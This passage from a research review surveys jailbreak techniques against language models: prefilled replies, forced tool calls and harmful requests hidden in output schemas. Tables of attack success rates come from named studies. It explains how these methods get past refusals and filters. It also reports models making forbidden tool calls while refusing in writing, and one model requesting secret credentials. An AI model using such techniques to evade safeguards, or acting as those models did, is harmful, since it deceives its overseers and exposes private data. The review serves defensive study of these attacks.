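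Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1%, though it gave partial help on up to 8% of requests. Anthropic says it tests for susceptibility to prefills, so specific training is a likely reason, but the experiment cannot confirm this. One weakness of the study is that DeepSeek V4 Flash judged all the replies, including its own. One of the researchers rescored 100 replies by hand and agreed with it on 92, but all 100 came from one condition on one model. Still, the differences in the table are too large for errors at that rate to explain.

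*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) covers more models, 32 in total, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. Openings written in the style of reasoning multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average, but the effect varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular model. The rate for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct rose about 160-fold, from 0.6% to 96.5%.

### What the attacker loses

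A prefill that gets past a refusal could still make the model's answers worse. To measure this, Struppek and colleagues put prefills at the start of answers to harmless questions from two standard tests, MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions).

With no prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. With an empty reasoning stage and a prefilled answer, its accuracy fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every strategy. The drop was 17.4 points for the strategy that imitates system messages, 37.7 for invented citations, and 33.9 for the sequence of instructions. The average drop on the science questions was smaller, at 14.8 points.

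Most of the damage probably comes from making the model skip its reasoning. The tailored prefill, which lets gpt-oss reason, lowered its scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. The Qwen3-Next models, which continued to reason, lost little or nothing under most strategies. The choice of prefilled text must also matter, because the losses with empty reasoning vary so much between strategies.

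How much this limits an attacker depends on the task. The ClearHarm requests are mostly for general information that a model can recall without reasoning, and gpt-oss often answered them at length with none. Answers that need a long calculation or a new design would suffer more, but the study did not include requests for these. On the ClearHarm requests, an attacker with all the prefills does about as well as one who uses an abliterated model, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals.

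### Why other studies report such different rates

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that at least one of their three prefills succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma 7B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. The best single prefill reached 77% for Llama, so the other two added 13 points. For Gemma and Qwen, the extra attempts added almost nothing. Success rates were high for Llama and Qwen even with only three attempts per request, far fewer than FAR.AI's 115.

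The researchers compared prefilling with GCG, a well-known attack that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of characters to add to the prompt. GCG's success rate was up to 82 points lower. It also took about 64 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while the whole prefill experiment took 7. They caution that their version of GCG performed near the bottom of the published range, so their results may overstate the gap in success, but the gap in computing time would remain.

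They then combined the two methods by searching for a string to put at the start of the reply, and named this *sockpuppetting*. The strongest version succeeded on 31% of requests against Gemma, more than any of the simple prefills. On Llama and Qwen it did worse than the best simple prefill despite using far more computing, so defenders should worry about simple prefills first. A follow-up test suggested that much of its advantage over ordinary GCG came from changing the target phrase, and less from placing the string in the reply.

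An earlier version of the paper used the same name for plain prefilling, and Kien Do (2026), a developer at the security company Trend Micro, follows that usage in *Sockpuppeting*. Do tested hosted and self-hosted models with 14 variants and 420 attempts per model. The results look much more reassuring:

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3% |
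| Qwen3-32B | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% (the service rejected the prefill) |

These rates are shares of attempts, while FAR.AI's are shares of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. If each of 14 attempts on a request had an independent 15.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 91% of requests. Gemini's real figure is probably lower, since successes tend to cluster on the easier requests, but the same behaviour can score 16% or close to 90% depending on how successes are counted.

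The zeros came from Amazon's service rather than the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% because the service refused to pass the prefill on, while FAR.AI's best strategy succeeded against the same family on more than 90% of requests. The service also blocked the attack on Llama 3.1 8B, for which Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had reached 90%.

It is less clear what the GPT-4o figures measure. Do's requests to GPT-4o went through Microsoft's Azure, which accepted a final message in the assistant role but may not have made the model continue it. According to Brůna and colleagues, OpenAI's own interfaces make the model start a new reply instead of continuing a supplied assistant turn. If Azure did the same, the model read the planted message as part of its history, and the attack was not a prefill.

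Do's tests also used different tasks, asking for malicious code or the model's hidden instructions. Leaking instructions is not harmful help in the sense used elsewhere. One of the successes shown is a one-line script that opens an alert box, a standard classroom demonstration of a web vulnerability. The most effective variants set up a false persona over several turns before the prefill, so it is hard to tell how much the prefill contributed. Because Do reports no attempts without a prefill, some of the successes may be requests that the model would have answered anyway.

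At the other extreme, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that Li and colleagues' adaptive prefills succeeded on more than 99% of requests for several leading models, including closed ones. Because the attack keeps revising its text, this rate, like FAR.AI's any-strategy rate, shows what a persistent attacker can achieve. It is a weaker guide to how often a single ready-made opening would work.

### Results on newer models

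A more recent FAR.AI test measured a single ready-made opening. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and described it as its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Two weeks later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, reported that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they used the same short prefill every time. The attack worked in every area they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. This result is more worrying than a similar success rate from trying many strategies, because an attacker who reuses one text needs neither a list of strategies nor a second model to write prefills. It also shows that a very large new model can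 still have this weakness.

Other attacks, however, can work as well as prefilling and take less time to develop. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official API in May 2026. The model refused every direct request. A prefill that imitated a completed safety assessment succeeded on 99.6% of requests and took about 150 minutes to develop. A false claim of special authorisation, placed in the prompt and system message, also reached 99.6% and took 45 minutes. A jailbreak posted on social media for an older DeepSeek model reached 100% without changes, took 15 minutes and used only the user's message. Blocking prefills on that API would not have stopped the last two attacks.

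## What happens when a model is forced to call a tool?

A model that is forced to call a tool can't begin its reply with plain text, which is where it would normally refuse. In the first systematic test, one attack on three models from 2024 succeeded 2% to 34% of the time without a forced call and 86% to 98% of the time with one. Forcing the call had much less effect on tasks that need several actions, because the model could still refuse after the first one. More recent experiments show that models often take harmful actions even when they are free not to, so banning forced calls would solve only part of the problem.

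### From the request to the call

Suppose again that developers have trained a model to refuse questions about the weather in Paris. A caller asks such a question and forces the model to call get_weather.

1. The caller sends the question, the definition of get_weather and a tool-choice setting that names the function.
2. The service turns these into tokens, ending with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In an ordinary request the model would now choose its first token, and would probably begin an apology.
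3. The service instead fixes the start of the turn as a call to get_weather. Anthropic does this with a prefill. Another service might block every token that does not open a call.
4. The model writes the arguments. If the service enforces the function's schema, the model has to fill in every mandatory field.
5. The model writes the closing marker, generation stops, and the application receives the call. The application can then run the function and send back the result.
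6. The model writes its next turn, in which it may be free to use plain text.

The model has to call a tool even if none suits the request. LangChain's *How to force tool calling behavior*, a guide to a programming library for language models, gives a harmless example. A model that must use a tool is asked "What day is today?" and responds by calling a tool to add 2 and 3.

A model forced to call a tool can still write a refusal in an argument that accepts free text, such as the location in get_weather, but not in one limited to a fixed list. It can also supply a useless value, such as an invented place. If the setting requires a call but does not name a tool, the model can pick a harmless one, unless the attacker offers only one tool.

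The model may also refuse at step 6, after the call. If the argument contains the harmful text, the attacker already has it. If the harm comes from running the function, the refusal is too late to stop that call but may prevent the next one.

### Harmful text in an argument

An early informal post, *Jailbreaking GPT-4 with the tool API*, gave examples of GPT-4 writing offensive or dangerous text in the arguments of forced tool calls. In these examples, the same instructions did not work in the system prompt without a tool. But the method failed on some topics, such as making bombs, and on others the system prompt alone was enough.

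Wu and colleagues tested the idea systematically in 2024 on six models, using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They published the work in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. Their attack puts the harmful request in the definition of a function that supposedly helps to write a novel. The function has one mandatory argument for the harmful text, and the definition asks for that text to open cooperatively and meet a minimum length. The user's message only tells the model to call the function. The function doesn't need to run, because the attacker can read the text in the argument.

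For each request, a separate language model suggested five types of text to ask for, such as a guide or a news article. The researchers tried either the first suggestion alone or up to five in turn, and GPT-4 judged the results. They compared the attack with three others that disguise a request as a coding task without using function calls.

| Model | Forced call, one version | Forced call, up to five versions | Best of the three other attacks |
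|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 88% | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% | 46% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 98% | 100% | 88% |

The forced call beat every other attack on every model with up to five versions, but with a single version it did worse than the best alternative on GPT-4o and equalled it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of these models were therefore easy to attack in other ways too. The forced call made the biggest difference on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had resisted the coding disguises better than most.

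Pelrine and colleagues had earlier tried to use functions to attack GPT-4. According to Wu and colleagues, they failed because they supplied the harmful request as an argument and looked for the harmful text in the model's final reply, where the model could still refuse.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model would refuse after the call in their own attack. They made the function return a fixed word and told the model in advance to print the argument if it saw that word. GPT-4o repeated the harmful text in its reply on 80% of requests with one version and 96% with up to five. These rates were almost the same as for the argument itself, so the model rarely refused after the call. The researchers then built a custom GPT, a user-configured version of ChatGPT, with the function as one of its actions. It produced harmful text for all 50 requests, but they do not say whether it could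 skip the call.

### How much of the effect comes from forcing

To find out why the attack worked, Wu and colleagues changed one part of it at a time. In one test they offered the same function but let the model decide whether to call it. In another they removed the function and put its text in an ordinary chat message.

| Model | Same text in chat | Model chooses whether to call | Forced call |
|---|---|---|---|
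| GPT-4o | 12% | 2% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 32% | 86% |

The last two columns differ only in whether the model is forced to call the function. Forcing adds 96 percentage points for GPT-4o, 64 for Claude and 54 for Gemini. Between the first two columns, the text moves from a message into a function that the model may ignore. This move accounts for about a third of the total rise for Claude and Gemini. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 12% to 2%, a difference of only five requests out of 50.

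When the model has a choice, the attack succeeds only if the model makes the call and then writes harmful text in it. If c is the chance of a call and h the chance that the argument is harmful, the success rate is

c × h

and forcing sets c to 1. If h were the same in both settings, GPT-4o would have called the function on about 2% of requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 35% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 37%. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the models made the call, so it is unclear whether the rest of the attempts failed because the models did not call the function or because they called it and wrote something harmless.

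Besides changing the format, the chat test removed the extra authority that function definitions get from their place in or near the system prompt. Gemini's safety filter may also have affected the results. It blocked about a third of the requests under two of the coding attacks and none under the function attack, which suggests that Google was not checking function definitions and arguments the same way as chat.

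It is also unclear how many versions of each request the researchers tried when they let the model choose. The forced rates in the table allow up to five. The researchers say they kept other settings constant, which suggests that the same limit applied, but they don't say so directly. If they tried only one version, the fair comparison would be with the single-version forced rates of 80%, 90% and 58%. The drop would still be large for GPT-4o and Claude, but Gemini's would shrink to 26 points.

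The 2% for GPT-4o comes from a single function design that Wu and colleagues wrote for forced calls, so it doesn't show that a model is safe when it can choose whether to call one. An attacker who could not force a call would try something else. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that an attack spread over several turns of a tool-using conversation had the highest average success rate of the attacks they compared on commercial models from five providers.

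A forced call combines two mechanisms described earlier, conditioning and the exclusion of a plain-text refusal. Wu and colleagues' defensive prompt asks the model to put its apology in the free-text argument. Without such a prompt, an apology is unlikely because the model is continuing a call that has already begun, in a field whose description asks for something else.

### Forcing the first of several actions

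*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller effect. Its benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, has 110 harmful tasks in four versions each. Each task needs two to eight different simulated tools, such as a web search followed by an email. Each run gets a harm score for how much of the task the agent carried out correctly. A separate judge decides whether the model refused, even after using some tools.

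On the private part of the test set, GPT-4o refused 49.2% of tasks when it could choose whether to call a tool and 34.8% when it was forced to call one. On the larger public part, the refusal rate fell from 48.9% to 40.5%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the condition as the provider's forced-calling option. They don't state which step they forced, or whether the model had to use a particular tool. They probably forced only the first step. An agent that must call a tool on every turn can never finish with a written answer, and according to a code example called *forcing tool use*, this would create an infinite loop. The high refusal rates under forcing also suggest that the models were soon able to write plain text.

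The harm scores support this reading. If a model refuses a share r of its runs, its average harm score H is

H = (1 − r) × H₁ + r × H₂

where H₁ is the average for runs without a refusal and H₂ the average for runs with one. Andriushchenko and colleagues publish H, r and H₁, and these determine H₂. The table uses the public tasks. In each cell, the first figure is for a free choice and the second for forced calls.

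| Model | Refusals | Harm score, all runs | Harm score, refused runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% → 40.5% | 48.4% → 57.7% | 5% → 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% → 63.3% | 11.1% → 33.9% | 1% → 12% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% → 63.1% | 20.7% → 42.8% | 2% → 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% → 84.5% | 14.4% → 29.5% | 4% → 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% → 80.3% | 13.5% → 26.9% | 0% → 12% |

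With forced calls, the models did more of the harmful task before they refused. Claude 3 Opus refused almost as often as before, yet its harm score doubled. On the private tasks, its refusal rate rose from 66.7% to 77.3%, and its harm score rose too. Refusal rates alone therefore understate the effect of forcing, although the higher harm scores may often come from a first step, such as a search, that does little damage on its own.

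The difference between these results and Wu and colleagues' makes sense because the experiments forced different things. Suppose a model refuses to help people find out the weather in Paris. In Wu and colleagues' design, the function would have a mandatory field for the forecast, so the forced call would already contain the answer. In AgentHarm's design, the task would be to look up the forecast, summarise it and email it to a friend. If only the lookup were forced, the model could still stop before sending the email.

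If a model refuses with probability q at each of n steps, independently, it completes the task with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Forcing the first step raises this to (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With q at 0.5, the success rate doubles from 50% to 100% on a one-step task, and from about 6% to about 13% on a four-step task. Real decisions are not independent, but the models in AgentHarm clearly did reconsider after the first step. If they had decided only at the start, forcing that step would have removed nearly all refusals, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused 80.3% of the public tasks. Reasoning models similarly reconsider after a prefill when they write harmful reasoning and then refuse at the start of the answer.

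Forcing also had less to change in AgentHarm, because GPT-4o went along with about half of the tasks without any attack and Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1%. Wu and colleagues also added a misleading story, while AgentHarm's forced condition used the plain request. In AgentHarm, too, a misleading prompt reduced refusals more than forcing did. A general-purpose jailbreak text, with no forcing, cut refusals on the public tasks to 13.6% for GPT-4o and 16.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception, refusing 90.5% of tasks with the jailbreak text but only 63.3% with forced calls.

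AgentHarm has no results with forced tool calls for Gemini or Llama models, because the researchers did not have access to forced calling for them. Its main results chart repeats these models' unforced scores in the forced condition, which could give the false impression that forcing has no effect on them.

### Written refusals alongside harmful calls

Later experiments left models free to decide whether to call a tool. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model acted as an assistant in a regulated field, such as finance or pharmaceuticals, with simulated tools that gave access to private data. Of the 17,420 runs, 13,533 contained a request that broke the rules, usually with a jailbreak. The rest contained legitimate requests, as controls.

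The researchers label a run GAP when the model makes a forbidden tool call but then refuses in its final message, which reveals none of the private data. They found 219 such runs across all six models when the system prompt included an instruction to check whether each action was authorised. These were about 5% of the roughly 4,500 rule-breaking runs with that prompt.

The rates of forbidden calls are higher when measured only across runs with a written refusal. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79.3%. Anyone who monitored only its written replies could badly misjudge what it had done. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate with the same prompt was 7.2%. With the safety prompt, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

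Cartagena and Teixeira write that the refusal and the forbidden call happen simultaneously, but the benchmark scores only the last message, which comes after all the calls have finished. A model might therefore look up a record, recognise it as private and decline to pass it on. Consistent with this explanation, 167 of the 219 runs contained exactly one forbidden call. The call still breaks the rule, since the query has already reached the database, but many of these runs may show a model that refuses late rather than one that refuses and makes the call anyway.

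Smaller models provide more direct evidence. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open-weight models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it wrote a refusal in the same turn. The refusal could not have been a reaction to the page, because the model had not yet seen it.

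Fetching a page does no harm by itself, so Nawal and colleagues also judged what the models wrote afterwards. On average, 74.5% of the calls led to a harmful answer. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of requests, but gave a harmful answer without fetching it for 59.5%.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls come from partly separate decisions, and that safety training has mainly shaped the text. In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced private details with placeholders in its reply but put the real values in the arguments of a tool call. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, because behaviour alone cannot show how the model reached either output.

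Some of Claude's failures have a different explanation. In one run, Claude identified the request as a manipulation attempt in its reasoning and listed reasons not to help. It then requested four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. Those controls blocked the calls, but in another setup they would have gone through. Across the benchmark, blocking forbidden calls cut the leakage of private data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Blocking did not measurably reduce the number of attempts, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about ten points.

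A model can also look safe just because it seldom uses tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls between 11% and 24% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in open-weight models. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

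This is a reason to expect forced calls to do the most damage to models that stay safe by not calling tools, since forcing removes that option. It isn't proof, because a model was probably most willing to help in the runs where it chose to call a tool. A more reluctant model might still give the tool a harmless argument when forced to call it.

### How much is due to tools as such

The GAP benchmark always gave the models tools, so it can't show whether they would have behaved better without tools. AgentHarm makes a rough comparison by rewriting some of its tasks as similar requests that needed only a written answer. Refusals rose from 50.0% to 72.7% for GPT-4o and from 88.6% to 95.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though some of the difference could come from the rewriting.

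The experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues described earlier avoids this problem because it kept AgentHarm's requests unchanged. It is also the closest thing to a forced-call test on models from 2026, although the researchers told the models to make a call and did not force them. Compared with plain conversation, refusals fell by between 16 and 84 percentage points across the eight models. For Qwen3-32B, they fell from 96.8% in conversation to 81.1% with tools visible and 29.5% with the instruction to call, so the instruction had the larger effect. The presence of tools had the larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, whose refusals fell from 89.2% to 71.5% and then 60.7% in the same conditions.

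A third comparison used ordinary requests that conflicted with a rule. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) simulated a bank that forbids transfers above $1,000 and forbids customers to split a larger sum into smaller transfers. *Tool affordance* means the model has a tool that makes an action possible. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received the same prompts and rules with and without a transfer tool, in 1,500 total runs.

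In one example, a model without the tool declined to move $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000. Depending on the type of request, Llama broke the rules in 12% to 85% of runs with tools, and Mistral in 0% to 76%. The rates were highest for requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment, and Llama's rate was lowest for appeals to an emergency.

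Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the detailed results this is true only of Llama. Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of runs for some types of request. The comparison is also uneven, because a model without tools can break the rules only in what it says, not in what it does. Since the requests were not malicious, the experiment is better evidence about whether models follow rules than about whether they refuse harmful requests. Even so, Llama's violation rate rose from zero to 63% on the plainest requests, which is hard to explain by anything other than the tool.

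But an agent usually has more than tools. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) studied five *harnesses*, the software and instructions that turn a language model into a scientific agent. In October 2026 they reported results for four GPT models on 50 requests to make a chemical compound more harmful. They sent each request directly, up to three times, and also used an adaptive attack called PAIR, which rewrites a request based on the model's earlier answers.

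| Model | Direct, model alone | Direct, five harnesses | Adaptive, model alone | Adaptive, five harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

Some harnesses made direct requests much more successful, but not against GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models. Every harness raised the adaptive attack's success rate against the three newer models. Some of these increases seem inflated because the attack was oddly weak against models without a harness. On GPT-5.5, for example, it succeeded on 2% of requests, while putting the requests in the past tense succeeded on 26%. An attacker who knew that trick would gain about 34 percentage points from the worst harness, rather than 58.

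The researchers then switched off the tools in two harnesses, Biomni and STELLA, and repeated the adaptive attack. With GPT-5.5, the success rate went from 56% to 60% for Biomni and from 54% to 52% for STELLA. With GPT-6-Luna, it went from 28% to 22% for Biomni and from 30% to 28% for STELLA. With only 50 requests and a single run of each attack, any of these changes could be due to chance, but all the rates remained far above the 2% for the models alone. STELLA kept a tool for running code, so the test was imperfect, but access to tools probably does not explain most of the effect in these agents. The instructions, the additional context or the repeated calls to the model may matter more, but Lee and colleagues do not claim to know which.

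It is also uncertain how dangerous the answers were. GPT-5.5 judged them, and no chemist checked whether they were correct. DrugAgent with GPT-5.2, the harness with the highest direct success rate, answered only 28% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 62% for GPT-5.2 alone.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Wu and colleagues' comparison using models released in 2026. Some current models reject forced calls, so the test would be limited to services that still allow them and to open-weight models. The most useful test would keep the function the same, vary only the tool-choice setting, and count separately how often the model declines to call the function, refuses inside an argument, and refuses after the call. Those counts would show whether newer models have learned to refuse within a forced call or still need the option of not calling.

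## Can an output schema carry a harmful request?

The caller writes the output schema, so it can contain a harmful request even when the accompanying messages look innocent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on three hosted models in *Output Constraints as Attack Surface*, an early version of their paper on schema attacks, and succeeded on an average of 95.8% of requests. In the final version, screening the schema's text cut the average to 7.9%. These results are good evidence that an unscreened schema is a security gap, but weaker evidence about why the models comply.

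### The conversation and the formatting rules

A request with an output schema has two parts, the conversation and the schema, which sets the format of the output. Zhang and colleagues call them the *data plane* and the *control plane*, terms from computer networking, where the control plane sets the rules by which data moves. The serving software turns the conversation into tokens for the model to read, and the schema into rules about which tokens the model may write.

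A filter that checks only the messages never receives the text of the schema, so it will find nothing wrong with the message "Fill in the report" even if the schema contains a harmful request. Such a request may need only one sentence, and OpenAI allows up to 120,000 characters of field names and fixed values in one schema, or roughly 20,000 words.

An output filter would have access to the harmful text, because the model has to write it out. But it can check text only after the model has produced it, which adds delay and cost. Zhang and colleagues got harmful replies from both OpenAI's and Google's APIs and inferred that neither company was checking outputs there. They also argue that a researcher's record of a harmful answer and its grade can look just like the output of an attack, so a filter that can't identify which words the caller fixed must block both or allow both.

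### How a fixed value steers the rest of the output

Suppose a caller sends the message "Fill in the report" with this harmless schema:

| Field, in order | What the schema permits | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| greeting | Any text | A greeting of its choice |
| city | Only "Paris" | Paris |
| month | Only "January" | January |
| description | Any text | A description of a cold, grey day in Paris |

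The conversation mentions neither Paris nor January. At the city field, the masking described earlier leaves only tokens that spell "Paris", so the model writes it even if Rome was more probable. The description is free text, but a sunny day on a Roman beach would contradict the city and month already in the output. The software forces the city and month, and the model then writes a description that fits them because it continues from the text already there.

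This resembles a prefill, except that the fixed text need not come first. If x is the conversation and s the fixed text, a schema can let the model write some free text u before s, so the free text v that follows has the probability

p(v | x, u, s)

With a prefill, u is empty.

OpenAI's service writes the fields in the order the schema lists them, so the caller decides where the fixed text appears and can add more of it later in the output. A model that refuses in the first field still has to fill in the rest, and Lyu and colleagues' experiments with harmful text inserted into refusals suggest that it will often abandon the refusal. A provider that bans prefills but accepts any schema therefore still lets callers insert their own text into the model's output.

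A fixed value may be weaker than a prefill in one respect, because it ends with a closing quotation mark and the next field starts afresh, whereas many effective prefills stop mid-sentence. In Brůna and colleagues' tests, planted reasoning that ended with a complete sentence had no effect on its own. The model can also write an apology in a free-text field, so a schema like this one makes refusal less likely but not impossible.

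### What the experiments found

The final study covers 13 commercial and open-weight models, five public test sets, two serving systems and two grammar engines (the programs that determine which tokens a schema permits). The test sets are AdvBench (520 requests), SORRY-Bench (440), StrongREJECT (311), JailbreakBench (100) and HarmBench (100). The attack used one query per request, so repeated attempts did not inflate the results.

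In the early version, Zhang and colleagues report results for eight models with the harmful request placed openly in the schema, and the 95.8% average covers only three of them. They tested the newest flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only with a variant that splits the request between the prompt and the schema. That variant succeeded on 94.3% to 99.5% of requests and was much harder to screen. The results therefore don't show whether those models would resist the simpler attack.

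GPT-4o complied with only 6 of the 520 AdvBench requests when the researchers sent them directly. When they put the requests in a schema, all 520 succeeded. The table gives averages over the five test sets for four models.

| Model | Direct request | Request in the schema | Quality score with the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.3% | 98.1% | 85.0% |
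| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | 90.1% | 82.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 22.2% | 97.4% | 73.7% |

The last column uses the StrongREJECT score, which measures how useful a harmful reply would be:

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings of at most 1. Phi-3.5-MoE almost always gave a harmful reply, but its replies were less useful than the other models'. When the schema included fixed text from GPT-4o's harmful answers, Phi-3.5-MoE's score rose to 83.0%.

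On average, the three hosted models complied with 20.6% of direct requests, so the attack added about 75 percentage points. The direct rate is this high partly because some test sets include requests that the models often answer without an attack. For example, GPT-4o complied with 33.9% of direct SORRY-Bench requests.

The 7.9% success rate with schema screening is well below the direct rate, so the screen must have blocked some requests that the models would have answered in an ordinary chat. It might also block harmless schemas, and a provider would need to know how many before adopting it.

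It is less clear which of OpenAI's defences the attack got past. GPT-4o answered 489 of the direct AdvBench requests with a short refusal. Zhang and colleagues guess that a separate filter produced these refusals, but their shortness is weak evidence of a filter, because models trained to refuse often use short stock phrases too, as Llama-2-7B-Chat did in Qi and colleagues' tests.

### Is it the enforcement or the disguise?

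Unlike a direct request, the attack takes the harmful request out of the conversation, asks for the answer as JSON, and forces the model to write both the request and an agreement to help. Zhang and colleagues measured success for direct requests and for the full attack, but not for versions with only some of these changes. The only evidence about the individual steps is their case study of token probabilities in Phi-3.5-MoE, described earlier.

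The most informative missing test would paste the same schema into the user's message and turn enforcement off. If the attack's success rate stayed near 95.8%, enforcement would add little beyond a way to bypass filters that read only the conversation. If the rate fell to around 20%, enforcement would account for most of the attack's success.

OpenAI's models probably do receive the schema's text, although Zhang and colleagues write that the intent hidden in the constraints is not exposed to the model. OpenAI's guide advises developers to give important fields clear titles and descriptions to improve the output, which would make no difference if the model never received them. GPT-4o may therefore have received the harmful text before it wrote anything. OpenAI's API also lets a model refuse outside the schema, yet none of the 520 AdvBench requests ended in a refusal. If the model did receive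 the text, putting it in a schema may have made the model less likely to refuse, even before the software forced any tokens.

*BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) supports this possibility with an attack that does not enforce the output format. The attack presents a schema as ordinary text in the prompt, as part of a supposed programming exercise, and it succeeded on an average of 89% of requests across 13 models. On three open-weight models, removing the schema from the prompt lowered the average from 94% to 35%, while keeping it but giving its fields neutral names lowered the average to 66%. A schema can evidently have a large effect just by being in the prompt, though the exercise also disguises the request, which Zhang and colleagues' attack does not do.

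Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas also compare their *BreakFun* attack with the enforced schema on the same models. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, *BreakFun* succeeded on 68% of requests and the enforced schema on 92%. They attribute the gap to control over decoding, which is plausible, but the attacks also differ in wording, and the two studies used different judging procedures. On Qwen2.5 32B, *BreakFun* succeeded on 100% and the enforced schema on 99%, rates too close to the maximum to reveal a difference. The 99% also comes from AdvBench, while *BreakFun* used JailbreakBench.

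An earlier attack on OpenAI's service has the same ambiguity. OpenAI released its schema feature on 6 August 2024, and *Bypassing OpenAI's Structured Outputs* describes a jailbreak that Cisco's researchers found within hours. On SORRY-Bench, 12.4% of ordinary requests produced harmful replies, compared with 15.8% through function calling and 52.9% with the attacker's schema. Refusals fell from 59.6% to 30.2%. The small effect of function calling suggests that the contents of the schema mattered much more than the structured format alone.

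Cisco describes part of the text as essentially forced, but in the code it published, that text appears in a field's description, and the caller's program checks for it after the model has finished. OpenAI's decoder probably did not enforce it. If so, the model followed the description because it could read it, which is another sign that OpenAI's service shows schemas to its models.

The best evidence that enforcing an output format can by itself make harmful requests more likely to succeed comes from code grammars. Zhang, Lu and Li stated each harmful request openly and changed only whether the software enforced a grammar. Enforcing it raised the average success rate on five models served through APIs from 22.0% to 67.4%. Under that grammar, a model can write a prose refusal only in comments and strings. A schema with a free-text field also leaves room for a refusal, so enforcing one could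 have a smaller effect.

Results could also vary between services. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) leaves providers' own schema features out of its experiments partly because they differ in how strictly they enforce a schema. The lower success rate on Gemini could reflect Google's implementation as much as the model's safety training.

### GPT-4o as the judge

GPT-4o judged the replies, including its own. The usual StrongREJECT procedure left more than 20% of replies ungraded because the judge refused to assess such offensive material. Zhang and colleagues stopped these refusals by using the feature they were attacking to constrain the judge's output to a fixed set of verdicts and ratings.

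Forcing the judge to give a verdict keeps the most offensive replies in the results, but it makes some verdicts harder to trust. As in the earlier code-only example, removing the refusal raises the probability of the model's other possible outputs, so if a judge would usually refuse, its verdict depends on the few cases where it wouldn't. Comparing the forced verdicts with human labels would show how reliable they are.

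A model that grades its own replies might favour their style or miss harm that it also failed to recognise when writing them. GPT-4o had the highest success rate and quality score in the table, but GPT-4o mini and Phi-3.5-MoE had success rates within two points of it, so favouring its own replies can't explain the main result. The quality scores are less certain because GPT-4o leads Phi-3.5-MoE by 15 points on that measure.

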